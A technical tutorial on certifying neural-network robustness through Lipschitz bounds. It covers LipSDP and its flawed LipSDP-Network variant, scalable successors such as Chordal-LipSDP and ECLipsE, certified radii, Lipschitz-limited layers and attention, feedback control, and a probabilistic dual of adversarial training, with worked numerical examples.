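LipSDP grew out of earlier work on checking single inputs. In *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019), Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas use quadratic inequalities to describe both the possible perturbations of an input and the network's activation functions. A semidefinite program then tests whether these inequalities together guarantee that the output stays in a safe region. Each input needs its own program. LipSDP applies the same kind of inequality to the difference between two inputs, so one program covers every input.

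Suppose the number going into a ReLU unit changes by $u$ and the number coming out changes by $v$. The output change has the same sign as the input change and is never larger, so $v/u$ lies between 0 and 1. A single inequality expresses both limits:

$$v\,(u-v)\ge 0.$$

For example, if the input goes from $-1$ to $2$, the output goes from $0$ to $2$. The input changes by $u=3$ and the output by $v=2$, so $v(u-v)=2$. This product is zero when the output doesn't change or changes by as much as the input.

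The same idea works for any activation function whose slope stays between two numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The inequality then becomes $(v-\alpha u)(\beta u-v)\ge0$. Fazlyab and colleagues call such a function slope-restricted and the inequality an incremental quadratic constraint, because it concerns changes instead of values. ReLU and tanh both have $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$. The paper uses the same limits for the sigmoid, which is valid but makes the bound looser than necessary because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4.

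### The matrix inequality

If two inputs to the one-hidden-layer network differ by $d$, the biases cancel and the input to hidden unit $i$ changes by $(W_0d)_i$. Let $v$ be the vector of changes in the hidden units' outputs. The network's output then changes by $W_1v$, and the goal is to prove that $\|W_1v\|^2\le L^2\|d\|^2$.

The activation functions supply one inequality per hidden unit, $v_i\big((W_0d)_i-v_i\big)\ge0$. Give each of them a multiplier $\lambda_i\ge0$ and consider

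$$Q(d,v)=\|W_1v\|^2-L^2\|d\|^2+2\sum_i\lambda_i\,v_i\big((W_0d)_i-v_i\big).$$

Suppose some choice of non-negative multipliers makes $Q$ non-positive for every $d$ and $v$. For any changes that the network can produce, the sum is at least zero, so the first two terms must together be at most zero, which is the bound. Any such choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. The multipliers have the same role as the dual variable $\nu$ in constrained training.

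It remains to check that $Q$ is never positive. Since $Q$ is quadratic, it can be written with a matrix:

$$Q(d,v)=\begin{bmatrix}d\\v\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top}\! M\begin{bmatrix}d\\v\end{bmatrix},\qquad
M=\begin{bmatrix}-L^2I & W_0^\top T\\ TW_0 & W_1^\top W_1-2T\end{bmatrix},$$

where $T$ is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. $Q$ is never positive exactly when $M$ has no positive eigenvalue, or in symbols $M\preceq0$. The entries of $M$ depend linearly on $L^2$ and on the multipliers, so minimizing $L^2$ subject to $M\preceq0$ is a semidefinite program. It is convex, and standard software finds its global minimum.

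The same proof works for a deeper network if we stack the changes in all the hidden layers into one long vector and use a multiplier for each hidden unit, which makes the matrix bigger.

### Two networks to check by hand

In the network for $|x|$, let the input change by $d$ and the outputs of the two hidden units change by $p$ and $q$. The second unit receives $-x$, so its input changes by $-d$. The network's output changes by $p+q$. With both multipliers equal to 1 and $L=1$,

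$$(p+q)^2-d^2+2p(d-p)+2q(-d-q)=-\big(d-p+q\big)^2,$$

which is never positive. LipSDP therefore proves a bound of 1, the true constant, where the product of norms gives 2. Moving $x$ from $-1$ to $2$ is a quick check. Here $d=3$, $p=2$ and $q=-1$, the output rises by $1$ from $1$ to $2$, and both sides of the equation equal zero.

Now change one sign. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes $x$ itself, so its true constant is again 1, and the product of norms is again 2. The output change is now $p-q$. With both multipliers equal to 2 and $L=2$,

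$$(p-q)^2-4d^2+4p(d-p)+4q(-d-q)=-(2d-p+q)^2-2(p+q)^2,$$

so a bound of 2 is valid. LipSDP cannot do better. At $d=1$, $p=1$ and $q=-1$, both constraint terms are zero, and $Q=4-L^2$ for any choice of multipliers. Keeping $Q$ from being positive there requires $L\ge2$.

With those values, both hidden units pass on the full change. This never happens in the real network, because one unit is on only when the other is off. Each inequality covers only one unit, so the inequalities don't restrict which units can be on together.

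No method that uses only the weights could prove a bound below 2 here. The matrix $M$ doesn't contain the biases, so LipSDP's bound must hold for every choice of biases. With a bias of 1 on each hidden unit, the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Both units are active when $x$ is between $-1$ and $1$, and the function equals $2x$ on that interval, so its Lipschitz constant is 2.

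### One multiplier per neuron or one per layer

The LipSDP-Neuron version uses a separate multiplier for each hidden unit. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier for all the units in a layer, which leaves far fewer numbers to optimise but usually gives a larger bound.

The difference matters most when the units in a layer have very different weights. For example, a network that applies ReLU to each of its two inputs has a true Lipschitz constant of 1. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and its outgoing weight by 0.1 doesn't change the function. LipSDP-Neuron still gives a bound of 1 because it allows a small multiplier for the first unit and a larger one for the second. LipSDP-Layer uses the same multiplier for both units and gives 5.05, and the product of norms gives 10.

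The gap can be much smaller. On their code page, Fazlyab and colleagues report bounds of 39.8 from LipSDP-Layer and 36.5 from LipSDP-Neuron for a network with random positive weights and hidden layers of 10, 30 and 20 units.

LipSDP can also be applied separately to blocks of a few layers, with different processors handling different blocks at the same time. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants, so multiplying the blocks' bounds gives a bound for the whole network. For ten absolute values in a row, splitting the network into ten blocks gives $1^{10}=1$. But splitting can loosen the bound because, like multiplying norms, it ignores whether changes in one block's output are in the direction that the next block stretches most. On the random network from the code page, splitting raised the LipSDP-Neuron bound from 36.5 to 37.7.

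### The error in LipSDP-Network

As first published, LipSDP had a third variant, LipSDP-Network, which Fazlyab and colleagues presented as the most accurate. It added a multiplier for every pair of hidden units, on the grounds that all the units apply the same activation function. For ReLU units $i$ and $j$ whose inputs change by $u_i$ and $u_j$ and whose outputs change by $v_i$ and $v_j$, the extra constraint is

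$$(v_i-v_j)\big((u_i-u_j)-(v_i-v_j)\big)\ge0.$$

This is false. Let the first unit's input go from 0 to 1 and the second unit's input go from $-1$ to 0. Both inputs rise by 1, so $u_1-u_2=0$. The first output rises by 1 and the second stays at 0, so $v_1-v_2=1$. The left side is $1\times(0-1)=-1$.

The earlier verification work uses a valid constraint on the values of two units at one input, based on the fact that $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ always lies between zero and $a-b$. The LipSDP proof mistakenly extends this constraint to changes by replacing ReLU with the function that maps a change in a unit's input to the change in its output. That function depends on the unit's starting input. An increase of 1 changes the output by 1 for a unit that starts at 0, but does not change the output of a unit that starts at $-1$. The extra constraint was based on the two units sharing a function,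 which they no longer do.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, reported the error. They came across it while developing a way to keep LipSDP's bound small during training. Their ReLU example uses a different pair of points, for which the printed value of $-2$ should be $-3$ but is negative either way. They also give a complete network for which LipSDP-Network fails:

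$$f(x)=\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5.$$

Between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$ this function is close to a cosine, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. Both hidden units receive the same change in input, $u_1=u_2=d$, and the output changes by $v_1-v_2$. Set the multiplier for the pair to 1 and the others to zero. Then

$$Q=(v_1-v_2)^2-L^2d^2-2(v_1-v_2)^2=-L^2d^2-(v_1-v_2)^2,$$

which is never positive, however small $L$ is. LipSDP-Network thus "proves" that a function shaped like a cosine is almost flat. LipSDP-Neuron gives a correct bound of 1 for the same network.

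The other two variants, LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer, are unaffected because their constraints follow from the slope limits of each activation function separately. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) describes these constraints as standard in later work. Pauli and colleagues restate the theorem for a diagonal $T$, which is all that these two variants need. Fazlyab and colleagues have since amended their lemma to allow only a diagonal $T$ as well, and the largest number of multipliers in their paper's summary is now proportional to the number of hidden units instead of its square.

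A follow-up from Penn had already repeated the error. Xue and colleagues developed a faster way to solve LipSDP, with a setting for how many neighbouring units to couple. As they coupled more units, the estimated constant fell by at least a factor of ten, which they presented as an improvement in accuracy. In a footnote added after publication, they acknowledge the counterexample and say that in general only the setting with no coupling certifies a bound. Their faster method for solving the program is still valid, but the smaller estimates are not guaranteed to be upper bounds. The original code page, written in 2019, has no warning about LipSDP-Network.

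### Tests on MNIST, and running times

Fazlyab and colleagues compared their bounds with those from CPLip and SeqLip on networks with five hidden layers, all of which classified more than 97% of MNIST test digits correctly. LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller bounds than either method. CPLip also gives a guaranteed upper bound, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of layers. SeqLip uses an approximate search and can return a number below the true constant. The error doesn't affect this comparison, which doesn't involve LipSDP-Network.

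The paper also claims that the bounds almost coincide with the true Lipschitz constants, but the evidence for that is weaker. Nobody had computed the true constants of these networks, so Fazlyab and colleagues used what they call the naive lower bound, which is the spectral norm of the product of the weight matrices, $\|W_\ell\cdots W_1W_0\|$. The network would have this Lipschitz constant if every activation function had slope 1 everywhere.

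For ReLU networks, the naive lower bound, computed from the product of the weight matrices, can be larger than the true constant. In the network that computes $x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, this product is $1\cdot1+(-1)(-1)=2$. LipSDP's upper bound is also 2, so the two bounds agree even though the true constant is 1. The naive lower bound is reliable if some input turns on every ReLU unit at once, or for a tanh network without biases, where every unit has slope 1 at $x=0$. Without a condition like these, a small gap between the two bounds doesn't show that LipSDP is accurate.

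The running times come from a 9-core processor with 16 GB of memory. For networks with one hidden layer, they were:

| Hidden units | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 s | 3 s |
| 1,000 | 28 s | 18 s |
| 2,000 | 201 s | 146 s |
| 3,000 | 735 s | 473 s |

LipSDP-Neuron takes about 140 times as long to run when the number of hidden units increases sixfold. Using a single multiplier for the whole layer reduces the time by only about a third at 3,000 units, because the solver still has to handle a matrix with a row for every hidden unit.

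Splitting makes the computation feasible for much larger networks. The largest in the paper had 500 hidden layers of 100 units each, or 50,000 hidden units. LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes on this network when it was split into blocks of five layers, and LipSDP-Layer took about 4. These times are little evidence that the resulting bound is useful. It is the product of the bounds for 100 blocks, so if each of those were 10% too high, the final bound would be too high by a factor of nearly 14,000.

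Image classifiers are even larger. LipSDP can handle a convolutional network if the user first rewrites it as a fully connected one, but a single convolutional layer with 64 channels at the full resolution of a CIFAR-10 image has 65,536 hidden units. Later methods such as *ECLipsE* (2024) reduce the computation by working through the matrix condition one layer at a time.

### From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

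Suppose a network gives the correct class $y$ the highest score at $x$, and let $g$ be its lead over the runner-up. An attack of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ moves the vector of scores by at most $L\varepsilon$. The most efficient way to close the gap is to lower the score of $y$ and raise the runner-up's by the same amount, $g/2$ each. That is a move of length $\sqrt{(g/2)^2+(g/2)^2}=g/\sqrt2$. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as $L\varepsilon<g/\sqrt2$, or

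$$\varepsilon<\frac{g}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The right side is the certified radius. For example, with $g=6$ and $L=8$ it is $6/(1.414\times8)\approx0.53$. If the only available bound on $L$ were 16, the certified radius for the same network and image would be 0.27. Once the bound on $L$ is known, certifying a new image requires only the network's scores and one division.

For attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the radius is much smaller. An MNIST image has $28\times28=784$ pixels, and changing each of them by $\varepsilon$ gives a perturbation of Euclidean length $28\varepsilon$. A Euclidean radius of 0.53 thus guarantees safety only up to a change of 0.019 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. To cover changes of 0.1, the radius that Yang and colleagues used for MNIST, the correct class would need a lead of about 32 instead of 6. This conversion is cautious because it also covers perturbations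 of the same Euclidean length that change a few pixels by a lot.

Fazlyab and colleagues used LipSDP to study how robust training affects a network. They trained MNIST classifiers in the ordinary way, with PGD, and with a method that minimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss. Both robust methods gave lower Lipschitz bounds than ordinary training. As the training radius increased, accuracy and the Lipschitz bound both tended to fall.

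A lower Lipschitz bound does not by itself show that a network is more robust. Dividing all the outgoing weights and biases of the last layer by 10 divides $L$ by 10 without changing any prediction, but it also divides every lead $g$ by 10, so the certified radius stays the same. The radius is therefore the better measure. Fazlyab and colleagues also computed it for each correctly classified test image, on networks with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 20 units. They describe the results as non-vacuous lower bounds on the size of the smallest successful attack.

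## Larger networks, built-in Lipschitz limits and what the bounds certify

LipSDP is slow on deep networks because its solver works with one large matrix that has a row for every input and every hidden unit. Most of that matrix is zero because each layer connects only to the layers directly before and after it. The non-zero entries form a chain of overlapping blocks, each covering two neighbouring layers. Xue and colleagues used this pattern in Chordal-LipSDP, the faster solution method from Penn. The method is valid only when it doesn't couple neighbouring units, and it then gives the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron.

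### Splitting the matrix

LipSDP requires a matrix with no positive eigenvalue. Reversing every sign turns this into a requirement for no negative eigenvalue, which is easier to illustrate. Take a matrix with two overlapping blocks and split it in two:

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&1&0\\1&m&1\\0&1&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1&1&0\\1&a&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&m-a&1\\0&1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

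The blocks share only the middle entry $m$, which the solver can split in any way into $a$ for the first block and $m-a$ for the second. The first block has no negative eigenvalue if $a\ge1$, and the second has none if $m-a\ge1$. A suitable $a$ therefore exists exactly when $m\ge2$. The determinant of the full matrix is $m-2$, so it too has no negative eigenvalue exactly when $m\ge2$, and checking the two small blocks is equivalent to checking the full matrix.

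A sum of matrices with no negative eigenvalues has none either, so if the large matrix splits into smaller ones that pass this test, it passes too. The converse is harder to prove. If the large matrix passes and its non-zero entries form a chordal pattern, such a split exists. The pattern can be drawn as a graph with a dot for each row and a line for each non-zero entry. It is chordal if every loop of four or more dots has a line joining two dots that aren't neighbours in the loop. Xue and colleagues prove that LipSDP's matrix has such a pattern, so splitting it loses no accuracy.

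For the largest test network, which had two inputs and 49 hidden layers of 50 units, LipSDP needs one constraint with 2,452 rows, while Chordal-LipSDP needs 49 constraints with at most 100 rows each. In tests on 50 random networks with 5 to 50 layers, Chordal-LipSDP was much faster than LipSDP on networks with more than about 20 layers. It was not always faster on networks with ten layers or fewer, probably because the solver must also make the smaller matrices add up to the original one.

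### One layer at a time

*ECLipsE*, by Xu and Sivaranjani at Purdue University, replaces the large matrix with a calculation that passes through the network once. Let $W_0,\dots,W_\ell$ be the weight matrices of a network with $\ell$ hidden layers, and assume that every activation function has a slope between 0 and 1. Start with $R_0=I$. For each hidden layer $k$, choose a diagonal matrix $\Lambda_k$ of positive multipliers and compute

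$$\Gamma_k=W_{k-1}R_{k-1}^{-1}W_{k-1}^\top,\qquad R_k=2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_k\Gamma_k\Lambda_k.$$

If every $R_k$ has only positive eigenvalues, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W_\ell R_\ell^{-1}W_\ell^\top$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The matrix $R_k$ contains all the information about the earlier layers that is needed to compute the bound.

The paper gives two ways to choose the multipliers. ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program at each layer, which also uses the next layer's weights. ECLipsE-Fast sets $\Lambda_k=I/s_k$, where $s_k$ is the spectral norm of $\Gamma_k$, without solving a semidefinite program. Neither method revises a layer's multipliers after choosing them, so the final bound can be looser than LipSDP's.

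For $n$ hidden layers of $m$ units, the number of operations grows as $n^4m^4$ for LipSDP, $nm^4$ for ECLipsE and $nm^3$ for ECLipsE-Fast. Doubling the depth multiplies the number of operations by 16 for LipSDP but only by 2 for the other two. On random networks with 80 units per layer and a 15-minute limit, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50. ECLipsE-Fast took 15.63 seconds on 50 layers of 1,000 units. ECLipsE is less suited to wide networks. With 50 layers, it exceeded a 30-minute limit once each layer had 300 units.

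The new bounds were close to LipSDP's wherever LipSDP finished. The comparison leaves out Chordal-LipSDP, even in its valid uncoupled setting, so the experiments don't show whether ECLipsE is faster than the best Penn method.

Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, noticed that any multipliers $\Lambda_k=(c/s_k)I$ with $c$ between 0 and 2 give a valid bound. ECLipsE-Fast uses $c=1$. For the two-unit network that computes $|x|$, whose true constant is 1, $c=1$ gives 1.41 and $c=1.99$ gives 1.003. But for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, $c=1$ gives 2, the smallest bound LipSDP can give, and $c=1.99$ gives 14.2. The best $c$ depends on the network, so Syed and Hu try several values and keep the smallest bound.

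They also derive multipliers that replace the spectral norm of $\Gamma_k$ with sums of the absolute values in its rows, which are faster to compute. Their best results compare with ECLipsE-Fast as follows:

| Network | ECLipsE-Fast | Best new bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, 100 units each | 18.79 | 17.32 |
| MNIST, 3 layers, 400 units each | 19.92 | 18.92 |
| Random, 50 layers, 100 units each | 39.53 | 37.43 |
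| Random, 100 layers, 100 units each | 74.57 | 67.64 |

These reductions of 5% to 9% increase the certified radius by about the same proportion. The row-sum bound was best on the random networks but worse than ECLipsE-Fast on three of the four MNIST networks. Syed and Hu didn't run LipSDP, so it is unclear how much of the gap to LipSDP their bounds close.

### Constants for one neighbourhood

Even the exact Lipschitz constant can overstate how sensitive a network is near a particular input. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has a global constant of 2, but its slope is only 1 outside the interval from $-1$ to $1$. An attacker who can move the input $x=3$ by at most 1 stays in the region where the slope is 1. A certificate based on the global constant still uses a slope of 2, so it covers only half the distance that the local slope would justify.

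A local Lipschitz constant covers only pairs of inputs within a chosen region, usually a ball around the input. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) extend their layer-by-layer method to compute upper bounds on this constant in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. They first bound the range of each hidden unit's input while the network's input stays in the ball, which narrows the limits on the slope of the unit's activation function. A ReLU unit that stays on throughout the ball has slope exactly 1, one that stays off has slope 0, and only a unit that might switch keeps the full range from 0 to 1. The method then uses these limits in LipSDP's inequalities and moves on to the next layer.

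For the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, LipSDP's best global bound is 2, but the local bound within distance 1 of $x=3$ is 1, the true Lipschitz constant. In that range, the first unit's input stays between 2 and 4 and the second's between $-4$ and $-2$, so the first unit is always on and the second always off. The output therefore changes by exactly as much as the input.

Xu and Sivaranjani report that as the ball shrinks, their bounds approach the spectral norm of the network's Jacobian (its matrix of slopes) at the centre. But the certified radius can't exceed the ball's radius, because the bound doesn't cover inputs outside the ball. Suppose the correct class leads by 6. If the local bound is 8 in a ball of radius 0.5, the formula $g/(\sqrt2L)$ gives 0.53, but the certified radius is only 0.5. If the bound rises to 10 in a ball of radius 1, the certified radius falls to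 0.42. The user has to search for a good ball and repeat the calculation for every image, whereas a global bound can be computed once and used for all of them.

Some local estimates are not certificates, because an attacker may find a steeper point that the sample missed. CLEVER, for example, measures the slope at sampled points near an input and extrapolates to the largest slope (reviewed in Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*).

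### Building the limit into the network

A developer can also train a network to have a small Lipschitz constant. One method in the review (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) adds the squared spectral norms of the weight matrices to the training loss. Another (Miyato et al., 2018) divides each matrix by its spectral norm. Both methods limit the product of the spectral norms. This product can be far above the true Lipschitz constant, so the methods may restrict a network more than its guarantee requires.

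A small Lipschitz constant is useful only if the correct class keeps a good lead. Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018) therefore add $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon L$ to the score of every wrong class during training. The loss is then low only when the correct class leads by more than an attack of size $\varepsilon$ could remove. A later paper on certified robustness by Fazlyab, Entesari, Roy and Chellappa, cited in *ECLipsE*, also addresses both the lead and the constant, through dynamic margin maximisation and improved Lipschitz regularisation.

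It is also possible to build each layer so that its constant cannot exceed 1, whatever values training chooses. An orthogonal matrix preserves every length, and the Cayley transform makes one from any matrix $A$ that satisfies $A^\top=-A$:

$$Q=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

For example,

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}0&0.5\\-0.5&0\end{bmatrix}\quad\text{gives}\quad Q=\begin{bmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{bmatrix},$$

which is a rotation. Training adjusts the free entries of $A$, and $Q$ remains orthogonal throughout. Trockman and Kolter (2021) do the same for convolutions by taking a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency.

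ReLU works poorly with such layers because it discards every change in a unit that is off. The $|x|$ network has two weight matrices of norm $\sqrt2$, and dividing each by its norm leaves a network that computes $|x|/2$. Anil and colleagues (2019) use the GroupSort activation function, which sorts its inputs in small groups and keeps every value. With groups of two, the first layer maps $x$ to $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, GroupSort reorders this pair as $(-|x|,|x|)/\sqrt2$, and outgoing weights $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$ give exactly $|x|$. Both weight matrices have norm 1.

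Researchers usually score such networks by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. Most of these certificates use Euclidean length, so the scores are not comparable with the $\ell_\infty$ scores on RobustBench. A Euclidean certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover the standard $\ell_\infty$ attack on CIFAR-10.

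Yang and colleagues' distance-based classifier shows that a Lipschitz limit does not by itself force errors when classes are well separated. But the limit makes training harder. If the score vector has Lipschitz constant 1, the lead of one class over another changes by at most $\sqrt2$ times the distance that the input moves. For two images of different classes at distance 1, the correct classes' leads can therefore add up to at most 1.41. In a two-class problem, the average cross-entropy on these images cannot fall below 0.40, even if both predictions are right. An ordinary network could lower its loss by multiplying all its scores by ten, but a Lipschitz-limited network can do so only by moving its decision boundary, and a boundary that widens the leads on easy images may misclassify harder ones.

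### Why attention has no global constant

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, pose a more basic problem because standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant that covers all inputs. A transformer represents a text as a list of vectors called tokens, and each attention layer replaces every token with a weighted average of values computed from all the tokens. The weights depend on inner products between tokens, so the tokens affect both the weights and the values being averaged.

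An example with three one-number tokens, $t$, $s$ and $-s$, shows this. Suppose the layer compares and averages the tokens without transforming them first. The first token's new value is the average of $t$, $s$ and $-s$ with weights proportional to $e^{t^2}$, $e^{ts}$ and $e^{-ts}$. At $t=0$ the weights are equal and the average is zero. A small increase in $t$ shifts weight from $-s$ to $s$. The slope at $t=0$ is $(1+2s^2)/3$, which is 1 for $s=1$, 67 for $s=10$ and about 6,667 for $s=100$. With $s=10$, moving $t$ from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to about 5.8.

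Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when tokens are unbounded, because it multiplies tokens together. The softmax function, which turns scores into weights, does not cause this. Luo and colleagues prove that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, correcting a value of 1 in earlier work. If the tokens stay within a ball, attention does have a finite constant, and the best such bound in the review grows roughly with the square of the ball's radius and the square root of the number of tokens.

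Kim and colleagues (2021) base the weights on the distance between tokens instead of their inner product. In the example, the weights become proportional to $1$, $e^{-(t-s)^2}$ and $e^{-(t+s)^2}$. At $s=10$ the two distant tokens have almost no influence, so the slope at $t=0$ is almost exactly 1. The general bound no longer depends on the size of the tokens, but for a text of $n$ tokens it grows as $\sqrt n\log n$.

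LipsFormer (Qi et al., 2023) gives a fixed length to the vectors that attention compares and averages. It also replaces layer normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation of a token's entries and so becomes arbitrarily steep when those entries are nearly equal. LipsFormer was designed mainly to make training more stable. The bound on its attention layer can grow as $n^2$ for $n$ tokens, which is too loose to certify much on a long text.

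JaSMin, by Yudin and colleagues (2025), keeps standard attention and adds a training penalty on the softmax function's sensitivity. That sensitivity is highest when two tokens share all the weight equally and falls to zero when one token has all of it. Their bound on attention still contains the square of the input's size, so the penalty can make a transformer less sensitive near its usual inputs but gives no global guarantee.

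Euclidean distance is also a poor measure of attacks on text, because attackers change characters or words, not vectors. Rocamora and colleagues (2024) train text classifiers whose Lipschitz constant is defined using edit distance, the number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. If each edit changes the correct class's lead by at most 1, a classifier with a lead of 2.5 will still predict the correct class after any two edits. Their method covers convolutional classifiers, which are much simpler than the language models that jailbreaks target.

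### Controllers in a feedback loop

The control problems that Fazlyab and colleagues had in mind avoid some of these difficulties, because sensor readings are numbers and small errors in them are natural perturbations. Suppose $x$ is a machine's deviation from its target and a neural network $f$ chooses the control signal, with $f(0)=0$. At each time step the deviation becomes

$$x_{\text{next}}=ax+bf(x).$$

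Since $|f(x)|\le L|x|$, the new deviation is at most $(|a|+|b|L)\,|x|$. If $|a|+|b|L<1$, the deviation shrinks at every step from any starting point. Control engineers call $L$ the controller's gain, and this is a simple case of a small-gain argument.

For $a=0.5$ and $b=0.2$, the proof works for any gain below 2.5. If LipSDP gives a bound of 2, the factor is 0.9 and the loop is stable. If the product of norms for the same controller is 4, the factor is 1.3 and the proof fails.

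The small-gain argument cannot prove stability for a machine that is unstable without its controller. With $a=1.1$ and $b=1$, the controller $f(x)=-0.5x$ stabilises the machine, because each step multiplies the deviation by 0.6. But the small-gain factor is 1.6, because it depends on the size of the controller's response and ignores its direction. One remedy is to keep the simple controller and add a neural correction to it. Any correction with a Lipschitz constant below 0.4 then keeps the total factor below 1.

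Controllers often have several outputs with different physical meanings, and a single Lipschitz constant for the whole output vector mixes them. Xu and Sivaranjani can bound the effect of chosen inputs on chosen outputs separately. They also use local bounds to compute a region that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from a given set of inputs. An engineer can compare this region with the machine's safe operating limits.

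## Rewriting the worst case as a distribution over perturbations

A Lipschitz bound covers every allowed perturbation, whereas adversarial training relies on the one that PGD finds. In their 2021 paper, Robey and colleagues replace that search with random sampling. They use duality to turn a bound that must hold for every perturbation into a probability distribution over perturbations, with more weight where the loss is high. Their conclusion that robust training doesn't need to find worst-case perturbations is too strong, as a one-dimensional example shows.

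### Infinitely many constraints

Fix the network and a single labelled image, and write $\ell(\delta)$ for the loss after the perturbation $\delta$. The largest loss is also the smallest number $t$ that no loss exceeds:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(\delta)=\min\{\,t:\ \ell(\delta)\le t\ \text{ for every }\delta\in\Delta\,\}.$$

Giving every image its own bound $t(x,y)$ turns robust training into

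$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\ \mathbb{E}\big[t(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\le t(x,y)\ \text{ for almost every } x,\,y \text{ and } \delta.$$

The problem no longer has an inner maximum, but it now has one constraint for each perturbation of each image. For a single image, it is a semi-infinite program, a problem with infinitely many constraints but finitely many unknowns, which here are $\theta$ and the number $t$.

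Any $t$ that satisfies the constraints is a certificate for the loss. For example, if the loss has Lipschitz constant $K$, then $t=\ell(0)+K\varepsilon$ satisfies them.

### Constraint prices become probabilities

The next step is to put a price on each constraint, as in the earlier example of Lagrangian duality. Suppose first that the attacker has only three perturbations, with losses of 1, 2 and 4. With prices $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\lambda_3\ge0$, the Lagrangian is

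$$t+\lambda_1(1-t)+\lambda_2(2-t)+\lambda_3(4-t)=t\,(1-\lambda_1-\lambda_2-\lambda_3)+\lambda_1+2\lambda_2+4\lambda_3.$$

Since $t$ can be any real number, the minimum over $t$ is minus infinity unless the multipliers add up to 1. The multipliers are non-negative, so when they add up to 1 they are probabilities. The dual problem is therefore to choose the probabilities that make the average loss as large as possible. Putting all the probability on the third perturbation gives the maximum, 4.

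When $\Delta$ is a continuous set, a function $\lambda(\delta)$ replaces the list of prices and an integral replaces the sum. The same algebra forces $\lambda$ to integrate to 1, so it is a probability density, and the dual problem becomes

$$\max_{\lambda}\int_\Delta \lambda(\delta)\,\ell(\delta)\,d\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lambda\ge0,\quad \int_\Delta\lambda(\delta)\,d\delta=1.$$

The network's non-convexity does not matter here, because $\theta$ is fixed and the problem is linear in $t$. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) covers the harder case in which $\theta$ is also an unknown.

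Proposition 3.1 in the 2021 paper states the result for the whole data distribution:

$$\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]=\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda\in\mathcal P^q}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\lambda(\delta|x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Each labelled image has its own density $\lambda(\delta|x,y)$. The proposition assumes that the $p$-th power of the loss has a finite integral, for some $p$ between 1 and infinity. The set $\mathcal P^q$ contains the densities whose $q$-th power has a finite integral, where $1/p+1/q=1$. In the main case $p=q=2$, so the squares of the loss and the density must both have finite integrals.

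This form makes the inner problem linear in $\lambda$. An equal mixture of two densities has an expected loss halfway between theirs, so the search over densities, unlike PGD's search over $\delta$, cannot get stuck at a suboptimal local maximum.

If the loss is continuous and $\Delta$ is a ball, we can prove directly that the two sides are equal. No average can exceed the maximum. For any level below the maximum, the perturbations whose losses exceed that level fill a region of positive volume, and a uniform density on that region has an average loss above the level. The average can therefore come arbitrarily close to the maximum, though this argument doesn't show that any density reaches it.

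### The closed form

For $p=2$, Robey and colleagues give a formula for the best density. Proposition 3.2 states that for each labelled image there are constants $\mu$ and $\gamma>0$ such that

$$\lambda^\star(\delta|x,y)=\frac{\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)-\mu\big]_+}{\gamma},\qquad \int_\Delta\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)-\mu\big]_+d\delta=\gamma,$$

solves the inner maximization. The bracket $[z]_+$ means $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. So $\mu$ is a cut-off. Perturbations with a loss below it have zero density, and above it the density is proportional to the excess. Choosing $\mu$ also determines $\gamma$, which makes the density integrate to 1.

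For example, let $\Delta$ be the interval from $-1$ to $1$ and let the loss be $\ell(\delta)=1+\delta$. The worst perturbation is $\delta=1$, with a loss of 2. At a cut-off of 1, the density is $2\delta$ on the interval from 0 to 1 and zero elsewhere. The average of $\delta$ is then $2/3$, so the expected loss is $5/3$. Other choices give:

| Density | Where it is positive | $\gamma$ | Expected loss |
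|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $-1$ to $1$ | none | 1 |
| Cut-off 0 | $-1$ to $1$ | 2 | 1.33 |
| Cut-off 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| Cut-off 1.9 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.005 | 1.97 |

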